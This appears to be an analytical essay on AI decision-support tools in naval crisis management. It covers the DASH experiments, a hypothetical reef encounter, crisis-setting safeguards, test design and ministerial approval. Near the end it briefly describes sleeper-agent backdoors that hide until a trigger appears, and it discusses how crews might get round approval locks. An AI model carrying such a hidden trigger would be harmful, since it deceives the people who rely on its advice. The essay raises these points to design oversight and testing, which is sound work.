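In the second DASH experiment, the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to read the 300 or so that one supplier produced for a single problem. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather.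 A quick look would probably miss such an error. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools, which was too short for all the checks a deployed system would need, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, Henley reports that people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

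The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand. The officer in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

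The people also forgot or misremembered parts of a 20-page briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. That advantage would matter in a crisis. But a plan can be tactically valid and still start a war, and the published results do not cover how an opponent would interpret the plans. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited.

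### A vessel approaches in routine conditions

In a hypothetical case, a patrol ship near a disputed reef detects a small vessel on radar 12 nautical miles away. The vessel is heading straight for the ship at 24 knots and sending no identification signal. The captain's orders allow fire in self-defence against an apparent attacker that comes within one nautical mile, which the vessel will do in 27.5 minutes at its present speed. It is in fact a fishing boat whose electrical system has failed. A man on board is badly hurt, and the patrol ship has the nearest doctor.

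The ship's AI-DSS combines radar, camera images, radio signals and shipping records. It estimates the likelihood ratio used earlier for false alarms, which is how much better the evidence fits an attack than harmless traffic. In the routine setting, it sounds an alert when the ratio reaches 20.

- **At the start**, the missing identification signal gives a ratio of 5. The tool displays the contact as a probable fishing vessel but sounds no alert.
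- **After five minutes**, the vessel has held a course straight towards the ship, which multiplies the ratio by another 5. The ratio is now 25, so the alert sounds. The tool shows its two best explanations, a fishing boat on passage and a smuggler. It suggests a radio call, a look with the ship's drone or an interception by boat.
- **After seven minutes**, nobody has answered the radio, and the watch officer launches the drone.
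- **After 14 minutes**, the drone's camera shows a man waving a sheet. The crew prepares to help.

The watch officer and the captain handled the incident themselves, and headquarters can read about it in the morning report. Extra explanations and a mandatory pause would have added work without improving the decision.

### The same vessel in a crisis

Now suppose the same boat approaches a week after a collision at the reef killed two sailors. Both governments have put their forces on alert, and the patrol's tool is in its crisis setting.

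- **At the start**, the alert sounds because the threshold is now 5. The tool asks the watch officer to note what the vessel might be before it shows its own answers. It then lists an attack, a deliberate close pass meant to provoke, ordinary traffic and a vessel in distress, with the evidence for and against each. A fifth line reads "none of these".
- **After five minutes**, the ratio is 25. The tool shows what this means under two assumptions about the base rate. If one such approach in 1,000 is an attack, the chance is about 2 per cent. If it is one in 50, the chance is about 34 per cent. The captain informs headquarters.
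- **After ten minutes**, jamming cuts the video link to the drone. The tool stops ranking the explanations and reports that its training data contain no close match for a lone boat and jamming together. It shows the latest radar readings and their age.
- **After 12 minutes**, the planning software suggests jamming a radar station on the rival's coast, because it infers that the station is guiding the vessel. The option is locked. Nobody has checked the inference, and an act against another state's territory needs a minister's approval. The same list offers waiting, turning away and calling the rival's local commander.
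- **After 15 minutes**, the vessel is six miles away and would reach the one-mile line in 12 and a half minutes. The captain turns away at 15 knots, which reduces the closing speed from 24 knots to 9 and stretches the remaining time to about 33 minutes. The rival commander answers the call and says the boat is not his.
- **After 25 minutes**, the vessel is four and a half miles away, and the ship's own camera can make out the man with the sheet.

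The rival commander might have lied, so his answer was weak evidence about the boat. The call still gave him a chance to explain the jamming and warned him that the patrol was worried. Turning away gained more than 20 minutes, but it meant leaving a position that both states wanted to hold. A rival who noticed this could send more fishing boats to push the patrol back. The tool should show the political downside of turning away next to the time gained, and leave the choice to the captain.

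If the boat had been an attacker, it would have crossed the one-mile line without stopping. The captain could then have fired in either setting without a pause or a call to headquarters.

### What changes between the settings

The crisis setting treats three kinds of act differently: acts that crews can undo, such as launching a drone or changing course; immediate self-defence to stop an attack already under way; and acts that would widen the conflict, such as boarding a foreign ship, firing before an attack or interfering with equipment on another state's territory. The numbers in the table are examples that a navy would have to replace with its own.

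| Feature | Routine setting | Crisis setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Likelihood ratio of 20 | Ratio of 5, but an alert alone justifies only acts that crews can undo | Inference from the rule for acting on alarms |
| Explanations | The best two, with more on request | At least four, including accident or distress, with evidence for and against | Partial evidence from TADMUS |
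| Machine inference | A small mark, with the source one click away | A label that stays with the claim, and no widening act on an unchecked inference | Inference from the Chinese ship incident |
| Options | Ranked by military value | Also waiting, moving away and contacting the other side, with no ranking | Evidence that models omit such options, inference about the remedy |
| Minimum review time | None | None for self-defence or acts that crews can undo, ten minutes for widening acts | Inference |
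| Approval | Watch officer or captain under standing orders, with higher approval for acts on foreign territory | Captain for self-defence, minister or named deputy for every widening act | Existing military practice, inference for AI advice |
| Missing or unfamiliar data | Continues with the last known data and shows their age | Stops ranking and lists what is missing | Evidence that models fail on unfamiliar data, inference about the remedy |

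A lower alert threshold means more false alarms. Suppose the ship meets 200 harmless contacts a day, of which 2 per cent reach a ratio of 20 and 10 per cent reach a ratio of 5. The crew would have four false alerts a day in the routine setting and 20 in the crisis setting. If each takes three minutes to check, the crisis setting adds up to an hour of checking a day, which the crew of a ship on alert can manage. In a strait with 1,000 contacts a day, checking would take five hours, and a navy might have to choose a higher threshold.

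The tool keeps the base rate separate from the ratio. If the software raised its estimate of danger whenever someone switched on the crisis setting, an officer who was already worried might count the same worry twice. Showing two base rates also lets headquarters see how much of the 34 per cent comes from the boat's behaviour and how much from the tension ashore.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues also suggest changing how alerts are worded. Instead of saying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", an alert would report how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. It should also give the number of cases. If unrest followed in nine of ten earlier cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to almost 100 per cent, and that range assumes that the new crisis resembles the old ones.

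Of the features in the table, the list of explanations has the best support, although the navy tested its display only as a whole. The benefit of asking the officer for an opinion first is also an inference. The ten-minute pause has the weakest basis. A pause helps if new evidence arrives or somebody uses the time to check, so the software should end it early when an independent source confirms the claim. If the pause ends without confirmation, the minister must still approve the act and should be told that the claim is unconfirmed.

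### Who switches the setting, and what if they switch late?

Political leaders should switch every unit in a region to the crisis setting when they declare a crisis. A fleet commander or captain should also be able to switch a unit earlier, because they may notice trouble before the leaders do. Only the leaders, or a deputy they have named, should be able to switch it back. These rules favor the crisis setting because using it unnecessarily is safer than failing to use it in a crisis. But cautious captains may switch too often, so headquarters should ask for a reason within a day.

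As with rules of engagement, the tool may suggest a switch but should not make one or prevent one.

Suppose leaders declare the crisis when the boat is already six miles from the patrol. The tool has been in its routine setting for 15 minutes. It sounded its alert five minutes later than it would have in the crisis setting, and the crew has seen only two explanations, neither of them a vessel in distress. Someone may already have copied "probable fishing vessel" or "probable attacker" into a report to headquarters.

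Changing the threshold would not fix any of this. When the switch comes late, the tool should reopen every machine inference that the crew accepted during the incident, show the explanations it had left out, and send a correction to everyone who received an unlabelled claim. The screen layout should stay the same so that officers don't lose time searching for a contact's altitude or range. If only five minutes remain, the crew cannot complete a ten-minute review of a widening act and will have to rely on self-defence and on acts that it can undo.

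Leaders may also never declare a crisis, so in both settings the tool should label machine inferences and require high-level approval for acts against a state outside the conflict, such as boarding the Chinese ship. The settings then differ mainly in how much they interrupt the crew.

Leaving the crisis setting on permanently would avoid late switches. But crews would hear five times as many false alerts every day, and after some months they might stop taking them seriously.

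### How to test the tool before buying it

A navy should test the tool with the people who will use it and with data the supplier has not seen or prepared. Reformatted spreadsheets helped the best tool in the third DASH experiment, but nobody will have time to produce them in the first hour of a crisis.

Organisers would assign teams at random to work without the tool, with its routine setting or with its crisis setting. All teams would face the same incidents. In about half, the approaching vessel would be harmless, and in the others it would attack. Some incidents would include forged radio messages or outdated shipping records. In others, the link to headquarters would fail, or the organisers would switch the tool off halfway through. Switching the tool off matters because Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who often defer to AI may lose the ability to assess a situation themselves.

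Senior officials should play their own roles. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends that senior decision-makers take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. Their participation would also show the organisers whether a minister understands the labels and the two base rates.

| Measure | How to record it | Result that should stop the purchase |
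|---|---|---|
| Explanations considered | Officers list them before and after seeing the tool's output | Teams with the tool drop the correct explanation more often than teams without it |
| Errors caught | Organisers plant false labels, old records and forged messages | The crisis setting brings no improvement over the routine setting |
| Attacks missed | Count hits on the ship in incidents with a real attacker | Teams with the tool lose more ships |
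| Widening acts | Independent judges classify each act without knowing which team chose it | Teams with the tool widen more of the harmless incidents |
| Time left for leaders | Minutes between the minister's first sight of the evidence and the last moment to decide | Leaders have less time than they would without the tool |
| Repeat queries | Ask each planning question 30 times | The advice changes between runs and the tool does not show this |

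To illustrate the fifth measure, suppose the minister must decide within 27.5 minutes of the first radar contact. A staff without the tool briefs the minister at 14 minutes, which leaves 13.5 minutes to decide. A staff with the tool sends the evidence at 9 minutes, which leaves 18.5. If that staff instead sends only a recommendation at 9 minutes and the evidence at 20, the minister hears of the problem earlier than without the tool but has only 7.5 minutes with the facts.

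The results should not be combined into one score, because large time savings could then offset two wars the tool started by mistake.

Such a test would be larger than most military experiments. If teams caught 50 per cent of planted errors in one setting and 70 per cent in the other, the test would need about 93 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Three groups would need 279 runs, or 47 teams playing six incidents each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because runs by the same team resemble one another. The TADMUS experiment had 32 runs. A navy could reduce the cost by testing tools in short simulator incidents first and keeping the full exercise, with ministers, for the few that pass.

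Passing the test would not show that the tool is safe. The ICRC warns that machine learning systems can fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate in testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Although a test can expose a bad tool, it cannot rule out a hidden trigger that the organisers never used. The navy would have to repeat part of the test after each update and record errors while the tool is in service.

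### Do pauses lose engagements?

The strongest military objection to adding a delay is that the opponent will not wait. Pfaff considers armed forces justified in using AI to gain a decision-making advantage over an enemy. Park and colleagues argue that faster movement and longer-range weapons make it increasingly hard for people to plan unaided. By this reasoning, a navy wastes its money if it buys a fast tool and then adds a delay.

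The DASH figures suggest that a force could gain some speed and still have some time for review. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the tools took less than one. Even after a ten-minute review, a staff with such a tool would finish about eight minutes before a staff without one. But an opponent who used the same tool and skipped the review would finish ten minutes before the staff that reviewed.

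During the ten-minute pause, the patrol can still shoot back, turn, launch drones or call for help, but it must wait to jam the coastal radar or attack first. In most stand-offs, a government loses little by delaying these two acts, and the delay may keep it from taking them against a state that had sent nobody.

In some cases, though, an opponent could land troops on the reef during the pause, and removing them might be much harder than arriving first. Leaders who foresee such a loss can approve a specific response in advance, such as landing their own troops if the opponent's boats cross a certain line. This lets them make the political decision in calm conditions, but they also accept the risk that a report of boats crossing the line is false.

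The pause also has less value after war has begun, because leaders have already decided to use force and a ten-minute wait before each strike on an approved military target could lead to deaths. A wartime setting could drop the pause for those targets but keep it for acts that would bring another country into the war or threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. The military would still need enough reviewers to check the target list, since the school in Minab was on land that the database described as an approved kind of target.

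The ICRC also argues for delay on the grounds that armed forces already use it. Its observations cite US Army guidance that treats slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. This supports waiting when a force has the choice, but has little bearing on a ship that is about to be hit.

### Will crews get round the checks?

People who face the same obstacle many times a day learn the quickest way past it. A captain could click through the evidence without reading it, or type "checked" in the box for reasons.

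The best protection is to use the lock rarely. In the specified tool, it applies only to widening acts in a crisis and to acts against outside states at any time. A patrol might encounter it a few times a year, while Maven's reviewers would encounter it thousands of times a day if it applied to every proposed target. The lock should also require a little work, such as selecting the passage in the manifest or the radar record that supports the claim. Headquarters could occasionally plant a false claim in an exercise to see whether anyone notices.

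A more serious way round the lock would be to call a widening act self-defence. The captain in the example might say that jamming the coastal radar protects the ship. The software should classify acts by their target and effect, and treat any act against a target on another state's territory as widening, whatever the captain calls it. This rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a missile battery on the coast has just fired at the ship. The captain then needs an emergency override, which should record the reason so that headquarters can review it afterwards. Some captains will misuse the override, and no interface can prevent that without also blocking legitimate defence.

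### Will a rarely used setting work when it is needed?

A setting that crews use only in a crisis may contain faults that nobody has found. Suppose that the supplier updates the software every month and each update has a 2 per cent chance of breaking something in the crisis setting. After two years without a test, the chance of at least one fault is 38 per cent:

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

If the navy tests the setting after every update and repairs any faults, the chance that it is faulty at any moment stays near 2 per cent. Crews also forget procedures, so they need regular practice. CSET's proposal for frequent certification would provide this practice if it required a unit to work through an incident in the crisis setting.

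The Close-in Weapon System shows that a navy can reserve a setting for special conditions. It is an imperfect precedent because that setting gives the machine more freedom, whereas the crisis setting gives it less. The gun's task also changes little from one missile to the next, while the crisis setting has to help people with situations they have not faced before.

It would help if the tool showed the same maps, labels and lists of evidence in its routine and crisis settings, with more of them open in a crisis. Officers who use the software every day for logistics or search and rescue would then have little new to learn.

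A crew that rehearses the crisis setting on its operational system could accidentally report a fictional attacker to headquarters as real, much as test data reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. The navy should run rehearsals on separate equipment where possible. If a crew has to use the operational system, every message should carry an exercise label that neither people nor software can remove.
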